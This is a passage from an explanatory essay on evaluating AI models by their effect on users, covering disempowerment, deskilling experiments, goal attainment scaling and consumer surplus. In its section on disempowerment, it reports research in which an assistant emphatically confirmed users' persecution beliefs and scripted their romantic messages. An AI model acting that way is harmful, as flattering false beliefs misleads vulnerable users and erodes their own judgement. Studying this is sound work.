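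Participants chose how much AI text to use, so part of the link between AI text use and quality may exist because people copied more when the assistant's text was good. Lepine and colleagues make clear that the load figures are estimated from the wording of a conversation, not from people's reports of how they felt.

Even a perfect measure of AI text would miss what the user contributed to that text. When the shop owner types in her winter figures and the assistant puts them into a paragraph, the paragraph matches the assistant's text, but the facts are hers. An evaluator who subtracted the share of AI text from 100% would give her no credit for them. The differences between the finance professionals suggest that the evaluator might also miss the skill with which some users choose what to keep.

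### Who relies on whom

Another approach is to look for moments when one partner builds on what the other has done. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) studied people and trained AI agents playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup. A player can fetch the onions and fill the pot alone, or put an onion on the counter for the other to pick up. Both strategies can earn the same reward, and a person may even make up for an agent that stands idle, so the reward doesn't show whether the two cooperated.

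Biswas and colleagues therefore count pairs of actions with a giver and a receiver. The giver's action has to bring about a condition that the receiver's later action needs:

effect of the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's action

When one player puts an onion on the counter, that meets a precondition for another player to pick it up. The two actions count as constructive interdependence if the onion ends up in the soup and the players haven't merely passed it back and forth in the same state.

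Biswas and colleagues paired some of the best available agents with people and with simulated partners, and found that the teams often earned high rewards with little interdependence. The agents often failed to respond when a partner tried to cooperate. In preliminary experiments, adding the measure of interdependence to the agents' training increased cooperation without lowering the reward.

The definition transfers fairly well to the loan application, even though these agents play a game rather than hold conversations. The shop owner is the giver when she supplies the winter figures, the assistant is the receiver when it redoes the forecast, and the figures end up in the application. If she pasted the assistant's draft back into the chat unchanged, that exchange wouldn't count. Deleting the promise to hire a mechanic is harder to classify because the promise isn't in the finished text.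 An evaluator could count the deletion only by making "contains no false promises" part of the goal, and the evaluator would have to know about the promise.

The measure also counts all constructive pairs equally, so telling the assistant the shop's name would count as much as telling it about January. More interdependence isn't always better, either. A cook who can fill the pot quickly alone may lose time waiting for someone to hand over the onions.

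### Augmented and automated conversations

Developers have records of far more conversations than any experimenter could collect. In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its assistant Claude, Anthropic (2026) classifies a conversation as automated when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no input from her. She might give a single instruction, such as asking Claude to translate a document, or a series of corrections, such as asking it to edit an email and then make it more casual. The other main category, augmentation, covers conversations in which the user learns, works through a task in several rounds or gets feedback.

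Anthropic classified 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai website and apps in November 2025 as augmented and 45% as automated. The augmented share had risen five percentage points since the previous report. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that it reached 53% in February 2026. Automation was more common among businesses that connected their own software to Claude through an API. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of their use as automated.

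"Augmentation" here refers to a type of conversation, not a measured gain. Anthropic doesn't observe how the same people would have done without Claude, so it can't calculate human augmentation from these records. A user who spends an hour revising a bad draft with Claude may gain nothing, even though the conversation counts as augmented, while an automated conversation may greatly help someone who needs a contract translated from a language she can't read.

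Some conversations can also fit more than one category. The shop owner asked for a draft and then had the assistant correct it, which could be labeled as a task handed over with one correction or as two partners working through a forecast. Neither label records the important part, which is that her correction contained facts the assistant didn't have. Changes in labeling can also affect the measured results. PPC Land attributes a sharp fall in automated API use by February 2026 to a shift in how workflows were classified.

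The product also affects how people divide the work. In conversations that produced a blog post or article, the median user of Anthropic's ordinary chat products went through 13 rounds with Claude. In Claude Code, a tool built for longer independent tasks, the median session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. Anthropic found that about two-thirds of the difference in Claude's autonomy between these products came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. The number of messages alone doesn't show how much a user contributed, because one prompt can contain a detailed outline or a few words.

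A user can do more work even when the assistant does more. Anthropic compared conversations about tasks typical of high-wage and low-wage occupations. In the high-wage group, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people stay involved when the work is more valuable. The number of turns doesn't show whether they do so because their judgement improves the result or because harder tasks take more attempts.

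### When users hand over their judgement

A user can be very active and still leave the important decisions to the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values.

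A transcript rarely shows what a user's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out conversations where disempowerment was clearly not an issue, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, the potential for distorted beliefs is severe when the assistant confirms a delusion, as is the potential for distorted value judgements when a user says she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance.

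| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her values | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in under 1% of those on software development. The overall rates are low partly because software development made up around 40% of Claude use.

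The last two rows of the table are probably underestimates. A user who regrets sending a message may never come back to tell the assistant, and one who still believes a conspiracy theory won't express regret about it. The ratings also contain errors. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones.

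In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and how long to wait before sending them. Users sent these messages with little or no change, then returned for the next one. Counting messages would make these users look active, but they left most of the wording and much of the strategy to Claude. Elsewhere, some people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and Sharma and colleagues give "it wasn't me" as one phrase expressing this regret.

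Another group of users supplied most of the ideas themselves. They described odd events at work or on social media as evidence that someone was persecuting them, and Claude emphatically confirmed their suspicions. They then added more events and more elaborate theories. Their contribution made them worse off because nobody challenged it.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and some may simply want to defer to an assistant. But they gave their ratings during or soon after the conversation, just as the shoppers rated a misleading chatbot highly before they learned what they had bought.

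### Why contributing more is not always better

The time the shop owner spends contributing is a loss to her unless it improves the application or she enjoys the work or learns from it. Her involvement may also lower the quality, as it did with the stronger assistant. When a user contributes a false belief, as the people who feared persecution did, a good assistant should reduce that belief's influence on the result.

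A small contribution from the user is not a harm in itself. Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deference and from the loss of a skill. By their definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a GPS receiver is not disempowered, because she can still see where she is and go where she wants. By contrast, they describe a person who cares about a forest but has no time to write a public comment on plans to clear it. If this person asks an assistant to write the comment and it misstates her position, her action no longer expresses her values, though she still knows what she thinks.

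The promise to hire a mechanic was a similar case. If the shop owner had missed it, she would have told the bank something she didn't mean. Deleting it took a few seconds and added no information to the text, but it let her make a decision about her own business herself. She could have left the layout and arithmetic to the assistant without giving up any such decision. An evaluator therefore needs to know which decisions the user cares about making before treating a measure of the user's contribution as evidence of benefit.

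What a user learns by contributing is a separate matter, and she may misjudge it. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. Users who automated more were about as likely as the others to report learning more with AI, and more likely to feel it had raised the market value of their skills. But as Anthropic acknowledges, people can lose skills while believing they are learning, so the survey can't rule out that these users were becoming less able to do the work themselves.

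## Can the user still do the work when the assistant is taken away?

People can misjudge what they have learned with an assistant, so an evaluator has to take the assistant away and test what they can do alone. For the shop owner, the natural time to do this is when she applies for her second loan. She may write that application more easily because she has seen a good one, or she may discover that she never understood how the forecast worked.

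Researchers distinguish reliance, over-reliance and dependence. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes reliance as the extent to which a user adopts the assistant's output. The shop owner relies on the assistant when she accepts its sums, which is sensible if the sums are right. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) uses over-reliance to mean following the assistant when it is wrong. The shop owner over-relies if she leaves a sales figure the assistant invented in her forecast. Dependence means she does worse without the assistant than if she had never used it.

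A user can show one of these without the others. A shop owner who accepts every forecast but works through the reasoning may get better at forecasting. Another who catches every false figure may still be unable to build a forecast from scratch. Planted errors can reveal over-reliance during assisted work, but detecting dependence requires testing the user without the assistant.

### How a withdrawal test works

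A withdrawal test measures how well users work without the assistant after a period of using it, and compares their performance with that of people who had no assistance. Suppose a researcher recruits 200 shop owners who expect to write several loan applications over the next year.

1. At baseline, everyone writes a forecast alone, and an expert marks it out of 100.
2. The researcher gives the assistant to a randomly chosen half.
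3. For a year, that half writes applications with the assistant and the other half writes them without.
4. The researcher takes the assistant away, and everyone writes a forecast for a new case of similar difficulty.
5. The expert marks these forecasts without knowing who had the assistant, and the researcher compares the two groups.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses K₀ for unaided ability at baseline and K₁ for unaided ability afterwards.

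| Group | K₀ | K₁ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| Never had it | 50 | 62 | +12 |

effect of the assistant on unaided ability = 56 − 62 = −6

The first group improved over the year, but its members are dependent by the definition above because they would have improved more without the assistant. A researcher without a control group would see only the rise from 50 to 56 and might credit it to the assistant.

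A missing control group can also make an assistant look harmful. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether some news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Using the chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but their accuracy alone on new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Rani and colleagues warn that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation.

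But if people had lost the skill, they should also do worse at the start of a session, before the chatbot appears. Accuracy at that point fell by only 6.8 points, with an interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. Tiredness after a long conversation could explain much of the larger fall, as Rani and colleagues partly acknowledge, and so could boredom with the study. Another 38 people started the study but dropped out or failed attention checks. A control group that judged the same items without the chatbot would have helped separate these explanations.

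The best-known evidence that experts lose skills has the same weakness. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses a study of experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. When working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is worrying, but other things may have changed at the clinics over the same months.

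A missing baseline matters less if the groups are large and everyone finishes, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. In practice, people drop out or the researcher has to exclude some, and without a baseline it is hard to tell whether the groups still match.

Control participants may also use an assistant secretly, which makes the groups more alike and any effect look smaller. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

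The final test also has to match the skill being measured. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026), participants solved a workplace problem, some of them with AI, and then had to explain its root cause without help. Their explanations can show whether they understood that problem, but not whether they could diagnose a new one.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

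*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short online experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could consult GPT-5 on the first 12, then lost access without warning for the last three. The model already had each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The control group worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and because wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign that a person had stopped trying.

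This experiment had no baseline. Liu and colleagues tried to leave out people who couldn't do fractions by dropping anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying its answers. In total, exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so good solvers probably made up a larger share of the remaining control group than of the remaining AI group.

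Liu and colleagues saw the problem and, in the second experiment, used a short unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude. Each group then lost about 12% of its members. The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group / control | Difference in standard deviations | Skipped: AI group / control |
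|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, no pretest | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading, with pretest | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The loss in fractions shrank from 17 points to 6 once the exclusions were fair. The evidence on persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The first experiment had the flawed exclusions, and the difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second, so the claim that AI makes people in general give up sooner depends mainly on the 168 readers.

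Participants also earned the same whether or not they solved the problems, so they had less reason to keep trying than a shop owner who needs the loan. Some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a tool that made the work easy. Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last until the next day or grow with months of use.

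Maier and colleagues gave 704 people in Britain a similar fraction task, but their assistant offered guidance by default and gave the complete answer only when explicitly asked. Participants also knew from the start that they would be tested without AI. Those who had practised with this assistant solved 62% of the test problems and those who had practised alone solved 65%, a difference that was not significant. With groups of about 140, the experiment could easily have missed a true loss of 6 points. Still, fewer than 40% of the people with the basic assistant ever asked for a complete answer, whereas in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used GPT-5 mainly to get answers.

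### Practice and exams at a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments in a real school, which also had a more demanding test. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised it, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

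Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem and was instructed to give hints but not the answer. In the table, each tutor's score is the average score of the pupils with only books and notes, out of 100, plus the tutor's estimated effect.

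| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged, though the data are compatible with a loss or gain of two or three points. The pupils with books did at least as well in the exam as either GPT group, but an evaluator who looked only at practice scores would have ranked them last.

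Bastani and colleagues found that GPT Base's errors explained little of the loss, even though it gave the right answer to the practice problems only about half the time. To test this, they compared problems on which it often erred with problems on which it rarely did. They concluded that pupils had mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch", and the most common message to it was a request for the answer. If they are right, a more accurate model would not remove the harm.

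Pupils who used GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

### Learning something new at work

Shen and Tamkin tested adults who already had most of the relevant skills. They hired 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had ever used. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write all the code if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

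The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, though it is about 15% of the total.) The AI group wasn't faster on average by a statistically significant amount, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group learned this by making mistakes and fixing them. The typical control participant ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. But the experiment was small, and people who needed Trio for their jobs might have taken more care to learn it. Both researchers worked on the study through Anthropic, which has no obvious interest in finding that assistants impair learning.

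Having an assistant helped other learners. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use ChatGPT scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, or about 6 percentage points, on a later test without it. They were also more likely to break the rule against outside help during that test, which may explain part of the gain. They were still ahead a week later, though their lead was smaller in the July 2026 version of the paper than in the March version.

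The difference in tests may explain some of the contrast with the Turkish school. Contractor and Reyes tested students on facts and concepts, which an assistant can explain, whereas Bastani and colleagues tested pupils on solving problems, which takes practice. The undergraduates also mostly asked for explanations, and only 16% of those allowed AI used it to draft their essays.

A single average over such studies isn't very informative. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming education and found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. The studies differed in, among other things, whether students could still use AI in the test.

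Few experiments include a test long after people have used the assistant. Fan describes one that does, by Barcaui, in which 120 students studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

### Ten years of maths problems

Experimenters decide who has an assistant and for how long, and most have studied a few hours of use at most. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) instead looked for signs of ordinary use in the records of ALEKS, a maths platform with more than four million students a year. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

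The records don't show who used AI, so Rismanchian and colleagues compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot within seconds, but a graph problem requires her to read a plot and manipulate it on screen. If students were using chatbots to skip the work, their behaviour should have changed more on word problems than on graph problems.

In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, and did not detectably change among fifth-graders. On placement tests, response times to word problems also fell, but only when nobody was supervising, so students had apparently not just become faster at them.

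To see whether students had also learned less, Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would previously have had a 70% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 64% chance. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. A change in teaching or in the ability of new students would not easily explain both the fall in supervised scores and the rise in unsupervised ones.

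This is good evidence that many students used AI in unsupervised work, and weaker evidence that they learned less as a result. The interval for the estimated fall in the odds runs from 2% to 44%. The study times and test answers also come from separate sets of records, so nobody can check whether the students who hurried through their word problems were the ones who later got them wrong. If newer assistants can also solve the graph problems, the comparison will understate the effect.

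### Which ways of using an assistant preserve learning?

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of their AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had worked.

| What they did | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
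| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking the assistant to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people in the last row were the slowest and scored lowest, although they sent between 5 and 15 messages each. Typing out the assistant's code by hand didn't help either, since those who did scored about the same as people who pasted it. Trying to understand the code seems to have helped, but each row has only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little.

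People also chose how to use the assistant, and those who ask for explanations may be better learners to begin with. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who asked GPT-5 mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, and people who asked for hints solved 76%. But people in the AI group who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither of these last two groups had help, so most of the 12-point difference probably comes from the kind of person who declines help. The gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers could partly have the same cause.

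Experiments that randomly assign people to different assistants avoid this problem. Bastani and colleagues' comparison of GPT Tutor with GPT Base is the clearest example, though GPT Tutor differed in two ways, since it had both the correct solutions and instructions to give hints. Fan points to another trial, in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. Fan also observes that these trials assign people a type of assistant but don't control how they use it, since a person can read hints passively or check a finished answer carefully.

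Maier and colleagues tried to change how people worked with an assistant without restricting what they could ask it for. After each practice problem, some participants read a short note on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. These participants asked for complete answers less often, and their odds of solving a test problem were 51% higher than those of participants who had an assistant but no notes. The interval around that estimate just includes no effect, so the result needs repeating. Even with the notes, participants did only about as well as those who had practised alone.

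Other participants in Maier and colleagues' study earned fewer points for a problem if they asked for the full answer. They used the assistant less overall but did no better on the test.

Beginners may need more direct help. In a semester-long trial that Fan reviews, students who received direct advice on their work were more likely to revise it than students who received only questions to reflect on, apparently because beginners often didn't know how to act on the questions. If the shop owner asked for a forecast and the assistant replied, "What do you think affects your sales?", she might switch to a different assistant. It could instead draft the forecast, point out that it had assumed sales were even from month to month, and ask her to correct the months she knows about.

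In most of the successful cases, the user still did the part of the work that the test later measured. For the shop owner, this could mean estimating each month's sales herself and having the assistant criticise the result. This would take her longer, and the extra time is well spent only if she needs to be able to forecast.

### When is a lost skill a cost?

A withdrawal test estimates how much ability someone has lost or failed to gain, but it can't show whether that person should care. It would find people dependent on their calculators for long division, but few of them mind that they can't do it quickly. If the shop owner applies for a loan every five years and can always use an assistant, learning to lay out an application may not be worth her time.

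Whether a user should keep up a skill depends partly on how often she will have to work without the assistant and how much she would lose when she does. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that she has to write an application alone, and that without the skill it would take her ten extra hours. Her expected loss is 0.02 × 10 hours, or 12 minutes a year. If keeping up the skill takes three hours of practice a year, she should let the skill go.

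The same 2% would lead to a different conclusion for a doctor, because a missed growth could become cancer. Pilots are in a similar position. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so they could still fly safely when it failed.

Even a user who never loses access to the assistant needs to be able to check its work. Suppose one draft application in 20 contains a false figure that would cost the shop owner €10,000 if she missed it, and her chance of noticing it falls from 80% to 50% as her understanding of forecasts fades. Her expected loss rises by 0.05 × 0.30 × €10,000, or €150 per application. This may well exceed the value of the time she saves by not thinking about the forecast.

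Better assistants reduce this problem by making fewer mistakes, and a second assistant or an accountant could do some of the checking. But whoever checks would still need her winter figures, and she has to understand the forecast well enough to realise that they matter. Checking also doesn't require every skill that the work once did. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly for this reason, and tested whether people could read code, find faults and understand the concepts. A programmer needs these skills to supervise an assistant, and the AI group was worse at them.

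Learners have more to lose than people who already know their trade. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a pupil who never masters them will struggle with algebra. At 14, the pupil can't know which skills she will need later, while the shop owner has a fairly good idea of what her business requires. Most of the experiments above concern skills people were still learning. There is much less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already had, and the study of the doctors cannot establish the cause.

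How quickly a person can recover a skill matters too. If the shop owner could relearn the bank's form in an afternoon, forgetting it does her little harm. Learning to judge whether a year's figures look plausible would take her much longer, and she might not notice that she lacked this skill until the loan officer called. A withdrawal test for her should therefore ask her to write a forecast, and also to find and explain a mistake in one she is given.

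## Is the user better off for having the assistant?

The shop owner may be glad of the assistant if it helped her open the workshop, even if she never learns to write a forecast alone. Whether she is better off depends on what she wanted and on the rest of her life, so the same response can help one person a great deal and another not at all. Suppose two other shop owners receive the same forecast. One has an accountant who would have written it anyway, so she gains almost nothing. The other sees from it that she couldn't keep up the repayments and decides not to apply for the loan, so she may gain the most of the three.

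Researchers have four main ways to measure this kind of value. They can ask people to set goals and check later whether they reached those goals, or follow people with diaries and surveys. They can also find out how much money people would want in exchange for giving up the assistant, or take it away from some people and see what changes.

### Goals set in advance

Doctors in rehabilitation have a similar problem. Turner-Stokes points out in *Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation* that getting about independently in a wheelchair is a success for some patients and a failure for others, though a standard mobility test would score them alike. Goal attainment scaling gives each patient their own test but scores all the tests the same way. Kiresuk and Sherman proposed it for mental health clinics in *Goal Attainment Scaling* (1968).

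Before treatment begins, someone chooses the patient's goals and describes up to five possible outcomes for each. The most likely outcome scores 0, better ones score +1 or +2, and worse ones −1 or −2. The descriptions should be concrete enough for a stranger to apply. The shop owner might agree on these descriptions with an evaluator before she opens the assistant.

| Score | The loan | The loan officer's questions | Her time |
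|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | The bank refuses | She can't answer any | Six evenings or more |
| −1 | The bank lends part of the €30,000 | She answers some | Four or five evenings |
| 0 | The bank lends it all at the standard rate | She answers most, using notes | Three evenings |
| +1 | The bank lends it all at a reduced rate | She answers all, using notes | Two evenings |
| +2 | Reduced rate and no personal guarantee | She answers all without notes | One evening |

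She can also give each goal a weight, w. If x is the score for each goal, the overall score is:

T = 50 + 10 × Σwx / √(0.7 × Σw² + 0.3 × (Σw)²)

The square root is the standard deviation the weighted total would have if each goal's score had a standard deviation of 1 and every pair of goals had a correlation of 0.3. Kiresuk and Sherman suggest 0.3 when nobody knows the real correlation. Dividing by the square root puts the scores of people with different goals on one scale, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

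Suppose the shop owner gives the three goals weights of 3, 2 and 1. She gets the loan at the standard rate (0), answers every question using notes (+1) and spends four evenings on it (−1). Her weighted total is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 and the square root is 4.54, so T is 50 + 10/4.54, or 52.2. If she had cared most about her time and chosen weights of 1, 2 and 3, the same results would have scored 47.8. Turner-Stokes has found that weights usually make little difference and considers it adequate to leave them out.

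An obvious way to cheat is to set easy goals. If people set realistic ones, the average score should be about 50, so a much higher average is a warning. Kiresuk and Sherman's better safeguard is to set the goals first and then assign treatments at random. Easy goals then raise the scores in both groups, so the comparison is still fair. *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease* describes a recent trial of rehabilitation by mobile phone that used this design. Before random assignment, each participant set one goal to be scored three months later.

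Turner-Stokes compares the method to measuring with "a piece of elastic" and recommends using standard measures alongside it. *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* lists the main criticisms, including subjective scoring and uneven steps between levels. For the shop owner, going from a refusal to part of the loan may matter far more than getting a lower rate, but each is worth one point. Luck also affects scores. One of Turner-Stokes's patients had passed her driving assessment but scored −1 for driving because her adapted car hadn't arrived.

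An evaluator of an AI assistant also has to record the user's goals before the assistant can influence them. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) describes a trial in which a chatbot helped working adults set goals and the researchers measured progress two weeks later. Such help may be valuable, but an assistant that suggests modest goals lowers the standard it is judged by.

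But goals fixed in advance can turn out to be wrong. The owner who learned from the forecast that she couldn't afford a loan would score −2 for not getting one, even though avoiding the debt was the main benefit. An evaluator should let her revise a goal, and should record her reason and report the score on both versions.

### Diaries, follow-up surveys and satisfaction

A diary can record benefits and harms that nobody anticipated. The shop owner might note each evening what she asked the assistant, what she did with the answer and whom she would otherwise have asked. Researchers can then use a follow-up survey to ask her how it turned out. A transcript would not show what people do after the conversation, and they do seem to act on what assistants tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health,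 careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

Most surveys ask instead how satisfied people are, which is less informative. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 users in late 2025. Its comparisons of seven assistants are based on a second wave of 237 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude averaged 3.80, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both averaged 3.78. No difference between any two of the seven was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But only 45 people rated Claude, and the interval around its average runs from 3.50 to 4.10, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

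Users' ratings depended more on which assistant they had tried first than on which one they were rating. People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had tried another assistant first rated it 2.82. This 1.34-point gap is wider than the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated assistants. Awan and colleagues suggest that people anchor on the first tool they use. People who switch may also be harder to please, or may have needs that ChatGPT meets poorly.

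Narrower questions separated the products better. Users rated Claude 4.00 and Gemini 3.19 for technical tasks, a significant difference, but their overall satisfaction with the two did not differ significantly. Evaluators comparing assistants should therefore ask about particular kinds of work. However, Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums, and nearly 80% of respondents used AI daily, so people who had given up on an assistant were less likely to take part. Satisfied users also might have done just as well without the assistant.

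### Effects that take weeks or months

Satisfaction on one day can also differ from satisfaction later. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Google researchers, argues that developers mostly look for harm visible at a single moment and miss changes that build up over time. In its example, a user who mentions signs of depression ten times in one conversation may be curious, but a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be at risk. A system that ignores dates could treat the two cases alike because the amount of text is similar.

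They also point out that users' goals change over months, whereas the usual training methods assume fixed preferences. They want researchers to collect conversations over long periods, along with established measures of wellbeing and thinking, and developers to use the results in training. Their paper is a proposal and reports no new data. They acknowledge that controlled trials usually last only weeks, lose participants and may change how participants behave, since they know someone is recording them. Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems but can't establish causes, and companies hold most of them.

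*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that first impressions fade. The researchers made versions of a language model that were friendlier and more personal, or colder and more formal, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points.

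Over the same month, users of the friendly versions reported growing sadness when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" that persists while "liking" declines. They found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. But friendly and cold versions got almost the same helpfulness ratings throughout the month. First impressions therefore seem to be a better guide to an assistant's usefulness than to its charm.

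The evidence for effects that take a year is weaker. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 adults from an experiment that had found no measurable rise in dependency over five weeks. A year later, those who had reported stronger motives for using AI also reported more problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with other parts of life. This held for every type of motive, from escaping stress to getting information. But they measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so some of it may have existed from the start.

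### What people would want to be paid

The third method asks how much money a user would need to be paid to give up the assistant. If the shop owner would refuse €50 to go without it for a month but accept €100, it is worth between €50 and €100 a month to her beyond what she pays for it. Economists call this value consumer surplus, and the smallest sum she would take is her willingness to accept. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, used large online experiments to estimate the consumer surplus from free digital services, which is largely absent from sales figures.

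In August 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Wall Street Journal* that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of about $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for four of the main providers (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). Collis explains the calculation in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*. At the end of 2024, he and his colleagues surveyed 2,000 people chosen to represent American internet users. They offered each generative AI user one randomly chosen sum to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The average value came to $98 a month, which for 82.3 million users over 12 months is about $97 billion.

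A single yes or no doesn't reveal a person's exact price, but many people's answers can be combined into a curve showing the share who would refuse each amount. When the offer was $1 to give up all their tools, 56% of users preferred to keep them. That share fell to 42% at $20 and 12% at $400. The area under the curve is the average price.

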